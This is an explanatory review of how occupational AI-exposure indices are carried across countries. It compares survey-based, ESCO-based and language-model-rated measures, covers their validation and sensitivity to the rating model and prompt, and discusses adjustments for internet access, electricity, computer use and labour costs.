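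The design of the British index may also make occupations look more uniform than they are. The models rated each activity once for each broad occupation group, so all workers in a group share one rating for "writing long documents", whatever kind of documents they write. The index captures differences in which activities matter to workers, but it doesn't capture differences in how they carry out the same activity, which could be especially large between countries.

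### Carrying the British ranking to 22 countries

Henseke and colleagues tested whether their ranking holds abroad. They used a language model to rate the activities in the 2023 round of PIAAC in the same way, then scored 84,560 workers in 22 countries from the workers' own answers. Separately, they assigned each worker the average British rank for their one-digit occupation and broad industry.

The imported British ranks predicted the workers' own ranks well. A one-unit difference in imported rank was associated with a difference of 0.73 in the worker's own rank, after accounting for country, education, age, sex and test scores. With occupation alone, as in most exported indices, the figure was 0.70. Average exposure transferred less well. It was 0.49 in the PIAAC data, above the 0.29 to 0.46 that the nine models gave for Britain, but the different questionnaire could explain the gap.

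This is some of the best evidence that a national ranking can be used elsewhere, because the comparison relies on foreign workers' accounts of their own jobs. But the groups are very broad, and PIAAC covers mostly richer countries. The 22 countries are pooled, so a good average could hide a poor match in one of them. Even exact averages for every combination of occupation and industry leave 22% of the variation in workers' ranks unexplained, and an index built on broad occupation codes would miss that variation in any country.

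Researchers can also use the PIAAC ratings without importing British scores. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) does this for European workplaces. It classes the top fifth of jobs as highly exposed, then scores each two-digit occupation in each country by the share of its workers who hold such jobs. Clerks in Spain and Finland can therefore have different scores.

### Replacing American tasks with European skills

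The Agent Delegability Index allows a test on a larger set of countries. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño replaced its American task statements with the skills that ESCO lists as essential for each occupation. ESCO links every occupation to an ISCO-08 unit group, so this version needs no crosswalk either. One of the two original AI models rated the skills, using the same instructions.

Across unit groups, the European scores have a correlation of 0.88 with that model's O\*NET scores. The relationship with national income changes much more:

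| Source of the scores | Rise in delegable work per log point of GDP per person | Implied gap between two countries, one ten times richer |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET for all occupations | 7.23 percentage points | 17 points |
| ESCO for skilled agriculture only | 6.92 | 16 points |
| ESCO for all occupations | 4.66 | 11 points |

A correlation of 0.88 is therefore compatible with a gap between rich and poor countries that is about a third smaller. In both versions, every country has the same scores for the same occupations, so the slope depends only on how employment changes with income:

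> slope = Σ over occupation groups (score of the group × change in its employment share per log point of income)

Farm workers have low scores and become a smaller share of employment as countries grow richer, while professionals have high scores and become a larger share. The slope falls if the two groups' scores move closer together, even if professionals still score higher.

Because the formula is a sum, it also shows how much each group contributes to the fall. Replacing the scores for skilled agriculture lowers the slope by 0.31 points, about an eighth of the total fall of 2.57, so O\*NET's thin coverage of farming is not the main reason for the difference. Its farm scores could still be inaccurate for poor countries, because ESCO describes European farmers and both sources could be wrong about subsistence farming in the same way.

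The remaining fall is hard to interpret because ESCO lists skills rather than tasks, and the ESCO version weights all skills equally. A bricklayer's skills might include reading plans and keeping records, and each would count as much as laying bricks, which takes up most of the day. This could raise the scores of manual occupations and flatten the slope even if European and American work did not differ.

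Other results support this explanation, at least for the average. With ESCO, the world figure for delegable work rises from 35.2% to 38.0%. Giving all O\*NET tasks equal weight raises it to 38.6%. Using a single AI model matters little here, since that model's O\*NET figure is 35.3%. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño could isolate the effect of the list by recalculating the slope with equally weighted O\*NET tasks and the same model. If that slope were also close to 4.66, the weights would explain most of the fall. Without that test, the rerun mainly shows that the size of the gap between rich and poor countries depends on how researchers describe and weight the work, even when the ranking of occupations changes little.

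### What agreement between indices proves

The indices in this section mostly agree on which occupations are exposed, although they start from different task lists. This agreement would be strong evidence that rankings transfer if the indices' errors were unrelated, but they may agree because they all measure something simpler than exposure to AI.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared the AIOE and the Eloundou measure across 773 occupations with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each occupation requires:

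| | AIOE | Eloundou measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with cognitive ability | +0.85 | +0.70 |
| Correlation with manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Correlation with each other | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Rai concludes that both scores largely relabel cognitive work as AI exposure. In the AIOE, a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AI applications, so each application adds little information of its own. Both scores are associated with higher wages, but the association reverses once Rai controls for cognitive content. A study that finds better pay in exposed occupations abroad may therefore have found only that cognitive work pays better there.

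These correlations also allow a rough estimate of how much the two scores share beyond the divide between manual and other work:

> correlation with manual ability held fixed = (0.86 − 0.91 × 0.83) ÷ √((1 − 0.91²) × (1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.45

The agreement falls by about half. If cognitive ability is held fixed instead, the correlation is about 0.70. The two scores therefore share more than either ability index captures alone, though the rest could be some other general feature of office work.

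An exposure index can reasonably track cognitive content, because language models read, write and analyse, and jobs that involve a lot of this work ought to score high. Rai found that an older index based on the text of AI patents is almost unrelated to both scores and only weakly related to cognitive content, but this does not make the patent index a better measure of exposure. The British index, which correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with the AIOE and the Eloundou measure, still predicts AI use within broad occupational classes.

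The critique implies that a demanding test of whether a ranking transfers should compare occupations with similar cognitive demands, such as accountants and lawyers. Across all occupations, two indices can agree simply because both separate cognitive work from manual work. Before collecting their main ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño stated that a correlation above 0.80 with existing indices would mean that their own index added little. Its correlations with the Eloundou measure and the AIOE both exceeded that limit.

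Language models may also share errors. Henseke and colleagues describe a model's rating as the sum of four parts:

> rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + error of one model + random error

Averaging nine models reduces the last two parts but not the shared error. If all the models were trained on texts that describe accountants mainly in rich countries, their ratings could reflect much the same kind of accountant whether the task list is Polish, European or American. The three indices would then agree, but all could be wrong about accountants in Laos. The British index correlates equally well with the human-rated and GPT-4-rated versions of the Eloundou measure, which offers some reassurance, but those human raters were judging American work. A useful check would be to have the models rate only what local workers report doing, without job titles.

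Even data on actual AI use are not always independent of the scores they are used to test. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that one of Anthropic's measures of Claude use counts a task only if its Eloundou score is at least 0.5. The two measures therefore agree partly by construction. The British comparison avoids this problem because it used shares of conversations instead.

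Mouchel and colleagues also show that indices can agree on how occupations rank but disagree on how many workers are exposed. They had seven language models rate every O\*NET task and found that the biggest difference from the Eloundou measure was how much credit to give for software that does not yet exist. With half credit, their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the Eloundou measure does, and with no credit it counts more. They argue that no data can settle this choice. Two national indices can therefore report very different shares of exposed workers even if they rank occupations almost identically and people in both countries do the same work.

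## Language models that rate each task for each country

A language model can also produce country-specific exposure scores by rating the same task separately for each country. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) took this approach in *Global Automation Atlas*, published in May and revised in October. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classify 18,797 O\*NET tasks for 124 countries, producing about 2.33 million labels. The method needs no worker surveys, so the Atlas includes countries such as Mozambique and Burundi, which the survey-based studies could not cover.

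### From a country's name to a national score

For each label, the model receives a fixed set of instructions, a task title of 5 to 10 words and the name of a country. It gets no figures on wages or internet access, no occupation title and no description of how people there do the work. The instructions tell it to consider ordinary workplaces in that country around 2026 and to ignore leading firms, pilot projects and systems custom-built by donors. It then chooses one of four levels:

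| Level | Meaning | Counts as exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology cannot credibly reduce the labour the task needs | No |
| 1 | Technology helps, but people still do about as much work | No |
| 2 | Technology can take over a meaningful part, with people still central | Yes |
| 3 | Technology can take over a large part or most of the task | Yes |

The model's output must also include the kind of technology; whether it would mainly replace workers, assist them or do both; whether AI is essential to it; and a one-sentence reason.

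The Atlas is broader than the AIOE or the Eloundou measure because it also counts technologies such as payroll software and factory robots. AI is essential in only 64% of its exposed labels. But the Atlas is stricter in that the technology must be cheap and reliable enough that typical employers would cut labour.

A country's score is the share of all O\*NET tasks that the model puts at level 2 or 3, with each task counted once however many people do it. Unlike an exported index, the score keeps the mix of work fixed and lets task ratings vary between countries. South Sudan's 3.3% is therefore a share of the American task list, not of the work people in South Sudan do. Garg and colleagues separately combine the labels with employment data for 91 countries and find that richer countries are still more exposed on average.

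### What the labels show

National exposure ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Low-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 15%, and high-income countries in Europe and Central Asia average 56%. The increase with income is much steeper for some occupations than for others:

| Share of tasks exposed | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
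| General office clerks | 56% | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| Business and administration professionals | 23% | 48% | 62% | 70% |
| Health professionals | 6% | 16% | 27% | 34% |
| Market-oriented farmers | 8% | 25% | 43% | 55% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 6% | 20% | 39% | 55% |

The result for cleaners differs from the survey-based AIOE result for elementary workers, whose exposure showed no consistent relationship with national income. The two results may be compatible, because the Atlas counts cleaning machines and the AIOE does not.

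About half of exposed tasks are open to both replacement and assistance. Among the rest, more are open to replacement than to assistance in every country. Rule-based software accounts for over half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. AI is essential to roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and over 70% in the richest, so much of the Atlas's exposure in poor countries does not depend on AI.

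The Atlas also labels every task for the United States, which allows a direct comparison with a fixed American score. Replacing the local label with the American one would change 43.2% of labels from unexposed to exposed in low-income countries and 6.7% in high-income countries. The median correlation between a country's ranking of occupations and the American ranking is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones.

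This suggests that an American ranking works well in rich countries and less well in poor ones. But average differences between occupations and between countries account for about 93% of the variation in occupation scores, and the other 7% comes from occupations that depart from the usual pattern in a particular country. Scores in low-income countries are also bunched near zero, so relabelling one or two of an occupation's tasks could change its rank considerably.

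### Different labels for the same American tasks

The model does rate tasks differently within a country. In Burundi, it rates securities trading as unexposed on the grounds that the country lacks electronic markets, but it rates calculating bills as exposed because standard business software can do it. It also rates the same task differently across countries. Keeping an engineering department's records counts as exposed in Algeria but not in Guinea, where the model predicts that digital tools will help without saving much labour.

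The Atlas allows for differences in how usable the technology is, but not for differences in tasks or for errors in matching occupation codes. It uses the American task list and converts tasks to ISCO-08 with the same weights in every country. If engineering departments in Guinea keep no such records, the label describes work that nobody there does. Work missing from O\*NET gets no label. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, especially for informal work.

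The British index by Henseke and colleagues also gives its models a national setting, but it starts from activities that British workers reported. Job adverts could be another source of local tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) used a language model to extract tasks from vacancies and score them. Doing this in each country would replace the American task list for formal jobs, but it would miss most street sellers and subsistence farmers, who do not find their work through adverts.

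### The four validation exercises

The May version of the Atlas reports four kinds of checks, some of which the October revision describes in more detail:

| Exercise | Comparison | Result | Tests labels for other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other measures | American labels against the Eloundou measure and the AIOE | Correlations of 0.78 and 0.61 | No |
| | National AI exposure against the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index | 0.90, or 0.42 with GDP per person held fixed | Yes |
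| | AI exposure against AI use reported by European firms | 0.41 | Yes |
| Agreement between models | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini labelled the tasks with no country named | 95.0% within one level; 75.1% agreed on whether the task was exposed | No |
| Consistency of reasoning | Another model inferred the label from the stated reason | 99.0% correct on whether the task was exposed | Yes, but only internally |
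| | Three rewordings of the instructions, with no country named | 84–89% agreed with the original on whether the task was exposed | No |
| Plausibility | A search for reasons that contradict their labels | 0.11% flagged | Yes, but only internally |

The correlations of 0.78 and 0.61 are for the parts of the Atlas that most resemble each outside measure. Overall exposure correlates at only 0.22 and 0.10 with the same two measures, as one might expect, since it also counts robots and ordinary software.

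Agreement within one level is a weak standard on a four-level scale, because two raters choosing levels at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. The 99.0% is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the reasons can make the labels easy to guess, as when the reason is that software already replaces manual data entry. The test shows that labels and reasons match, but not that either is true.

Only the comparisons with the preparedness index and with European firms test labels for other countries against outside evidence. The preparedness index covers digital infrastructure, education and regulation, which all tend to improve with income, so the correlation falls by more than half when Garg and colleagues account for GDP per person.

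### Local knowledge or national income

A model given only a country's name could produce plausible labels based on information in its training data about how rich the country is. Nine indicators, including income, internet use and schooling, explain about 93% of the variation in average exposure across 68 countries. Real exposure probably follows development too, so this doesn't prove that the labels merely reflect income information from the training data. Within income groups, the same indicators explain only about 11% of the remaining differences, which could reflect local knowledge, national reputations or noise.

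The labels do not follow income exactly. China, a middle-income country, scores higher than every rich country. In the Middle East and North Africa, the four lower-middle-income countries average 48%, compared with 39% for the four upper-middle-income countries. The model is therefore using something besides income, but this could be a country's reputation for automation or conflict rather than information about its workplaces.

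A test against local worker surveys could separate these explanations. The survey would ask people in each occupation about conditions that automation depends on, such as whether their records are digital. Researchers could then fit:

> survey answer = occupation average + country average + (occupation's own slope × national income) + *b* × Atlas score + error

The country average removes everything that makes a whole country more or less digital. The separate slopes let income matter more for accountants than for cleaners. The coefficient *b* is then positive only if the Atlas correctly identifies occupations that are unusual for their country and its income.

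Suppose two countries are equally poor, and income predicts that half of accountants and half of shop workers in each keep digital records. In the survey, 70% of accountants and 30% of shop workers do so in one country, and the shares are reversed in the other. Labels based only on income would be the same in both countries, while labels based on local knowledge would be higher for accountants in the first and for shop workers in the second.

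The survey should be new, because the model's training data may include reports on older ones. Researchers could also repeat the test after swapping the names of countries with similar incomes. If *b* stayed the same, the names would add little information beyond income.

The October revision includes two comparisons close to this test, using data on firms instead of workers. In a World Bank survey of technology use in 12 countries, country-specific scores reduced prediction error by 12.6% compared with giving each industry the same score in every country, and they did better in 11 of the 12. But the same-score model contained no measure of national income, so income differences might explain much of the gain. After Garg and colleagues removed the averages for countries, industries and business functions, the Atlas explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation.

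The European comparison was a harder test because the rival model already included the preparedness index. Adding the Atlas reduced the typical error in predicting the share of firms using AI from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points, with improvements in 19 of 23 countries. Again, the gain came from broad differences. With country and sector averages removed, the correlation was −0.30, and the Atlas ranked sectors within countries about as well when its country labels were randomly reassigned. Anthropic's data on Claude use are slightly more favourable, but the link for individual tasks is very weak.

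These tests use broad industries and few countries, so they could miss real local knowledge. For now, the Atlas is reasonable evidence about which countries are broadly more open to automation, but not about which occupations in Guinea are unusual.

### How much the rater matters

The Agent Delegability Index shows how much a national or world figure can depend on the model that rates the tasks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño gave identical instructions to Claude Sonnet 5.5, their main rater, and Claude Haiku 5.5. The world figure is 35.3% with Sonnet and 51.4% with Haiku. Each model mostly repeated its own answers when asked again, so the gap is not random.

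The published 35.2% is close to Sonnet's figure because the index uses the lower level when the models disagree, so a task counts as delegable only if both models rate it as delegable. Taking the higher level would give 35.3 + 51.4 − 35.2 = 51.5%. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024) likewise used the lowest rating when its three models all disagreed, whereas the study of public-sector vacancies averaged eight scores. None of these rules can determine which model's rating is correct.

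The system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the task, matters about as much. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño normally used one line describing the model as an expert rater. When they replaced it with the software's default text, which describes the model as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks that Sonnet rated delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. Haiku's share barely moved, from 54.9% to 56.2%. These are unweighted shares of 1,500 test tasks, so they are only roughly comparable with the employment-weighted figures for countries:

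| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Low-income and lower-middle-income countries (22.5% and 28.3%) | 5.8 |
| Lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries (28.3% and 35.0%) | 6.7 |
| Upper-middle-income and high-income countries (35.0% and 48.7%) | 13.7 |
| Low-income and high-income countries | 26.2 |
| Sonnet and Haiku, world figure | 16.1 |
| Sonnet with the two system prompts, test tasks | 19.2 |

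Changing the model or the prompt thus affects the exposure figure more than moving between neighbouring income groups does. An analyst who compared a Sonnet-based figure for one country with a Haiku-based figure for another could easily rank the two countries wrongly. This risk is smaller within the index, because every country uses the same occupation scores, so a model that gives higher scores raises every country's figure. The gap between rich and poor countries would still change if that model raised scores for office work more than for manual work.

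Other indices have the same problem with levels. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models ranked occupations similarly and each gave a score of zero to about 43–44% of tasks, but their average scores differed. The seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used put 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that need additional software, compared with 41% in the Eloundou measure.

The choice of model could also affect the Atlas's differences between countries, because the model rates each task anew for each country. GPT-5.4-mini rated many of Gemini's level-0 tasks as 1 or 2 and many of its level-3 tasks as 2. Only the upward changes can affect whether a task counts as exposed, and level 0 is most common in poor countries. If GPT-5.4-mini's ratings differed in the same way when countries were named, they would probably raise exposure most in poor countries and narrow the gap with rich ones.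 Relabelling even a dozen countries with a second model would show whether this happens.

### Agreement with human ratings

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also had people rate 300 of the test tasks without seeing the models' answers. These ratings agreed closely with the models' combined rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Sonnet's agreement with the human ratings was 0.85 under the neutral system prompt but 0.61 under the default one, which is a good reason to prefer the neutral prompt.

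Although agreement between the people and the models was high, the people rated 45.7% of tasks as at least partly delegable, compared with 36.7% for the models' combined rating. The people considered 50 of the 300 tasks fully delegable, but the combined rating put 42 of those at partial delegation. The index's finding that only 2.5% of work can be handed over completely therefore depends heavily on how strictly a rater judges whether someone must check the result.

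The human check is weaker than the one the researchers had registered in advance, which required three people to rate all 1,500 tasks. They replaced that plan before looking at the main results, to save time and money. One of the two authors led the rating, with help from students. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so it is impossible to tell how much the human raters disagreed with each other, or whether the 9-point gap is large by comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 with web search also agreed closely with the combined rating (0.87), but it comes from the same developer as the other two models and may share their errors.

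Neither the people nor the models rated tasks for a particular country, so their agreement provides no evidence about transfer. A more relevant check would have people in Ghana and Poland rate the same tasks for their own workplaces, with several raters per task. Researchers could also give the model local evidence along with the country's name. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents about each task before labelling it. Using this system for the Atlas would let readers check whether a label for Guinea rests on any documents about work in Guinea.

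## Adjusting exposure for internet access and the cost of labour

An American exposure score can be too high for a secretary in Mali for two reasons. The secretary may do different tasks from an American secretary. Or the tasks may be the same, but the secretary can't use AI for them because the office has no internet connection, or because AI would cost the employer more than the secretary's time.

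The *Global Automation Atlas* uses a language model to assess the second problem. Other researchers have tried to measure it with survey data on computers, internet access and electricity. These adjustments go out of date faster than corrections for differences in tasks, because a new phone mast can connect thousands of workers without changing their tasks.

### Computers at work in Latin America

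The ILO's internet adjustment grew out of a joint study with the World Bank. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, took the ILO's 2023 exposure index and asked which exposed workers in Latin America use a computer at work. PIAAC covered only four countries in the region, so they used its worldwide data to estimate how computer use depends on a worker's occupation, age, sex and education and on national income and connectivity. They then predicted it for workers in 16 countries:

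> exposed and able to use AI = probability of exposure × probability of using a computer at work

In their example, workers in one group have a 23% chance of holding a job that AI could assist and a 70% chance of using a computer. About 16% of the group could therefore benefit from AI, while another 7% hold jobs that AI could assist but don't use a computer.

An estimated 17 million jobs in the 16 countries could benefit from AI assistance but lack a computer. They make up 44% of women's jobs suited to assistance and 50% of men's. According to direct answers in PIAAC, jobs suited to assistance and done with a computer made up just over 5% of employment in Mexico and Peru, while those done without one made up nearly 9%. In New Zealand, the figures were 11.8% and 2.3%.

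The multiplication probably exaggerates the shortage, because the model estimates computer use for whole two-digit occupation groups. If half the jobs in a group are exposed and half the workers use computers, the formula puts a quarter of the group in exposed jobs with a computer. But if the exposed jobs are the desk jobs, and the workers in those jobs are the ones who use computers, the correct share is half.

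### From computers to the internet

In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues extended the approach to 49 countries with 43% of the world's employment. They used the newer ILO–NASK index and replaced computer use at work with internet access. They had 32 surveys that recorded access and predicted it for another 18 countries. (The total is 49 rather than 50 apparently because Chile is in two of the surveys.)

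The surveys from Latin America and West Africa record whether a household has an internet connection, while PIAAC records how people use digital devices outside work. To make the two comparable, the researchers chose the PIAAC measure that came closest to the household figure for Chile (97.2% against 97.4%). Nearly everyone in Chile is connected, so this match is weak evidence that the two measures would agree in a country where half the households are offline.

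For the other 18 countries, they predicted each person's access from personal characteristics and national indicators such as electricity supply and mobile subscriptions. When they counted everyone with a predicted probability above 66% as connected, the model classified 83% of people correctly in the countries with data. How good that is depends on how many people were connected. If 80% were, labelling everyone as connected would be correct 80% of the time.

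The 83% is not a direct test of the final adjustment, which uses the predicted probabilities. If 100 workers each have a 70% chance of access, labelling them all as connected is wrong for 30 of them, but the predicted total of 70 is correct. The choice of countries is a bigger concern. Access is predicted for India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mexico, using a model trained on data from mostly rich countries, Latin America and six countries in West Africa. The adjustment for India therefore depends on whether a model fitted to other countries' data is valid there.

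Mali has direct data and shows how large the adjustment can be. Some 12% of jobs there are exposed to generative AI, but only 10% of the people in those jobs have internet access:

> 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012, or 1.2% of workers

In Switzerland, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them have internet access. Mali's exposure is roughly a third of Switzerland's before adjusting for internet access and less than a twenty-fifth afterwards. There is a similarly wide gap in access within a single occupation. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of those in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

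Across the 49 countries, 441.8 million jobs are in the two lower exposure gradients, which the researchers treat as suited to assistance. Workers in 66.9 million of these jobs (15.1%) have no internet access. In poorer countries, many of these workers are drivers. The true number without access is probably higher, because the sample covers only about a third of employment in low-income countries.

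Even in poor countries, most workers in jobs that AI could automate already have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2% of university graduates hold such jobs, and 72% of those workers have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that AI may disrupt poorer countries before it benefits them.

### Electricity in 25 countries

Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) make a much simpler adjustment in their World Bank study, *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. They applied the AIOE to survey data on about 3 million workers in 25 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, average exposure was 37 in low-income countries and 62 in high-income ones. Their World Bank blog post about the results, *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, mentions both electricity and internet access as limits on exposure, but the paper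 measured only household electricity.

About 41% of workers in the low-income countries had no electricity at home, compared with 5% in lower-middle-income countries. Within the low-income group, the share was 51% in rural areas and 9% in towns. Some surveys had no question about electricity, so some of these figures are based on estimates from similar countries.

Reducing a poor country's exposure by 41% would overcorrect. Many of the workers without electricity are farmers, whose scores are already low, and 62% of rural workers in low-income countries are in the lowest exposure category. But the electricity test is too lenient for office workers in towns, because a house can have electricity and no internet. Demombynes and colleagues report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

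They also argue that four-digit occupation codes reduce the overstatement of exposure in poorer countries. This is true of overstatement caused by differences in occupational mix. Nearly half of American agricultural workers in their data are production managers, while the most common farm job in the low-income countries is subsistence farming, and detailed codes separate the two. But a clerk in a poor country still gets the same score as an American clerk, and the researchers accept that their results are probably an upper bound.

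### Home access as a stand-in for AI at work

Home internet access is an imperfect measure of whether someone can use AI at work. A civil servant may have internet access only at the office, and a shop assistant may have it at home but have no device to use at work. In a household with one phone, the person who carries it may not be the person whose job is exposed to AI.

The survey found that only 10% of people in exposed jobs in Mali are online, which looks suspiciously low. Across low-income countries, 27% of people use the internet, and one would expect a higher share among people in exposed jobs because they tend to be better educated and better off than average. Internet use may be lower in Mali than in other poor countries, but the household question may also miss people who go online by phone.

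The adjustment also goes out of date quickly as phones spread internet access. In Peru, the share of people using the internet rose from 40% in 2015 to 74% in 2022. If the share of exposed Malian workers with access has risen from 10% to 30% since the 2021 survey, the adjusted figure has tripled to 3.6% without any change in Malian jobs. In the Latin American study, Gmyrek and colleagues note that growth in internet use often comes from phones and does not necessarily put a computer in the workplace. A worker can use a phone to ask a chatbot how to word a letter to a supplier, but a phone is poorly suited to working through a ministry's case files.

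The two ILO studies may also differ because one uses data on computers at work and the other on internet access at home. In the Latin American study, nearly half the jobs suited to assistance lacked a computer, while in the larger study only 15% lacked internet access. A market seller with a phone but no computer counts as connected only in the larger study. The figures are not directly comparable, however, because the larger study uses a newer exposure index and includes rich countries where almost everyone is online.

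The studies also disagree about automation. The earlier study predicted that around half of the jobs open to automation in Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras did not use a computer, and suggested that this might protect those jobs for a while. The later study found little protection of this kind in poorer countries. Both samples include Guatemala and Honduras, so applying both definitions of access to the same workers there would show whether the findings differ because the protection disappeared or because the studies define access differently.

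A worker's own internet access may be the wrong thing to measure for automation. A bank with internet access can replace a clerk who has none at home, and the employer can even be in another country. Gmyrek and colleagues cite Betai and Chen's (2025) study of an online labour marketplace, where outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39% after ChatGPT's release. Most of the clients were in rich countries and many of the workers were in poorer ones. Home internet is therefore a more sensible adjustment for jobs that AI could assist than for jobs it could replace.

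### The precedent of remote work

Economists faced the same transfer problem in 2020, when governments closed workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O\*NET to classify occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. They estimated that 37% of American jobs met this test, then applied the same classification to 85 other countries and found lower shares in poorer ones. As with AI-exposure scores exported from the United States, the estimates could differ between countries only because of their mix of occupations.

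Researchers corrected this measure in two ways, which correspond to the two problems with AI scores. A VoxEU column by the economists who made the second correction describes both. Garrote Sanchez and colleagues (2020) kept the American classification but lowered it where internet access was limited. Two members of that team, Viollaz and Winkler, later co-wrote *Disruption without Dividend?*.

Gottlieb, Grobovšek and colleagues (2021), in *Working from Home in Developing Countries*, used STEP data on what about 17,600 urban workers in ten countries do in their jobs. They ruled out remote work for anyone who repaired electronic equipment, operated heavy machinery, had a physically demanding job, considered customer contact very important or did not use email at work. This left only 9.3% of workers classed as able to work from home. An equivalent measure built from O\*NET gave a higher share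 than the STEP measure in 93% of occupations, and Dingel and Neiman's measure did so in 78%.

This is strong evidence that American data overstated how many people in poorer countries could work from home. The reason is less clear, because four of the five rules concern the work itself and the fifth concerns digital tools. When Gottlieb and colleagues replaced email with computer use in the fifth rule, the share rose by more than a third, from 9.3% to 12.9%. Repeating the comparison with O\*NET using only the other four rules would isolate the difference in tasks.

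The pandemic then provided a test that AI exposure has not yet had. In the second quarter of 2020, 13.3% of urban workers in Brazil and 10.8% in Costa Rica were working from home, not far from the STEP average. But the match was much worse for professionals:

| | Able to work from home, STEP | Worked from home, Brazil | Worked from home, Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 24% | 24% | 21% |
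| Professionals | 20% | 41% | 52% |
| Clerical support workers | 28% | 17% | 24% |
| All workers | 9% | 13% | 11% |

More than twice as many professionals worked from home as estimated from the local task data. Part of the gap probably arose because Brazil and Costa Rica are richer than most of the STEP countries and the surveys were seven or eight years old by then. Professionals also had a pressing reason to find ways to work from home. The correction was about right for the whole workforce but far too large for professionals, one of the groups most exposed to AI. An access adjustment based on old surveys could have the same problem.

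Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that their measure can be used in other developing countries, because differences between the ten countries explain under 1% of the variation once they account for occupations and worker characteristics. But such a small share can still reflect sizeable differences between countries, because nearly all the variation in a yes-or-no outcome is between individuals. With an average of 9.3%, a country share of 0.6–0.8% corresponds to typical differences of 2 to 3 percentage points between countries, or about a quarter of the average.

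### When AI costs more than the worker

A connected employer may still have no reason to buy AI. The Eloundou measure takes no account of what the saved time is worth, but an employer would compare it with the cost of AI:

> AI pays for itself if hours saved × hourly labour cost > cost of AI

The licence often costs much the same everywhere, while labour costs vary enormously. Gmyrek and colleagues put a basic licence for ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot at $20–30 per user per month in 2024 and noted that systems built into a company's own software can cost far more. The table uses $25 for the licence and an invented $200 for an integrated system, and compares two invented employers whose clerks do the same tasks:

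| Monthly gain or loss per clerk | Labour costs $20 an hour | Labour costs $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Licence that saves 20 hours | $400 − $25 = +$375 | $40 − $25 = +$15 |
| Licence that saves 5 hours | $100 − $25 = +$75 | $10 − $25 = −$15 |
| Integrated system that saves 20 hours | $400 − $200 = +$200 | $40 − $200 = −$160 |

For the same tasks and technology, all three options save money at the higher wage, but only one does at the lower wage. A simple licence for a heavy user is worth buying almost anywhere, since it breaks even at a wage of $1.25 an hour. Low wages mainly rule out occasional use and expensive custom systems. They limit automation more than assistance, because taking over a clerk's work usually requires connecting AI to the employer's records.

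The hours AI saves also have to be worth something. An employer who pays a clerk a monthly salary gains nothing from freeing 20 of the clerk's hours unless the clerk has other work to do or the firm can employ fewer clerks. A self-employed trader has no wage bill to cut. Checking the AI's output also takes time, which reduces the hours saved.

Even in the United States, much of the work exposed to AI may be unprofitable to automate. The Latin American study cites Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who calculated that computer vision would cost too much for most American businesses to automate exposed work with it immediately. The gap between exposure and profitability should be larger where wages are lower, but it would be wrong to apply the same discount to every occupation in a poor country, because a bank's lawyers may earn many times what its clerks do. Prices also change quickly, and free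 chatbots remove the licence cost altogether. It therefore makes sense to keep the cost comparison separate from the exposure score, so that an analyst can update one without rebuilding the other.

### Counting one gap twice

The usual corrections for task content and internet access overlap. *Disruption without Dividend?* contains both corrections, and the one for task content relies heavily on whether workers use a computer. Gmyrek and colleagues report the two sets of results separately, so their published figures don't subtract the same gap twice, but anyone who multiplied them together would probably do so.

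Adjusting an exposure score for internet access can remove the same workers twice if the score has already been corrected for computer use. Suppose an occupation has ten workers. Six have a computer and an internet connection, and AI could do half of their work. The other four have neither and cannot use AI. Average usable exposure is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If a task correction based on computer use has already lowered the occupation's score from 0.50 to 0.30, multiplying by the 60% who have internet access gives 0.18, which is 40% too low.

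The recalculated AIOE has the same problem, because it already gives lower scores to workers who never use email, including those whose offices have no internet access.

Separate national statistics on computer use and internet access can't establish how many exposed workers have both. If 60% use a computer and 60% have internet access, the share with both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 36%, which is right only if computer users are no more likely than other exposed workers to have internet access. They usually are more likely, so the true share is probably closer to 60%. Access is also correlated with the mix of occupations, which may be why Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that AI use across 101 countries closely follows their index even though it doesn't adjust for connectivity.

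The overlap disappears if researchers measure tasks and access for the same person:

> usable exposure = average over workers of (exposure of the worker's tasks × 1 if the worker can use AI at work, or 0 if not)

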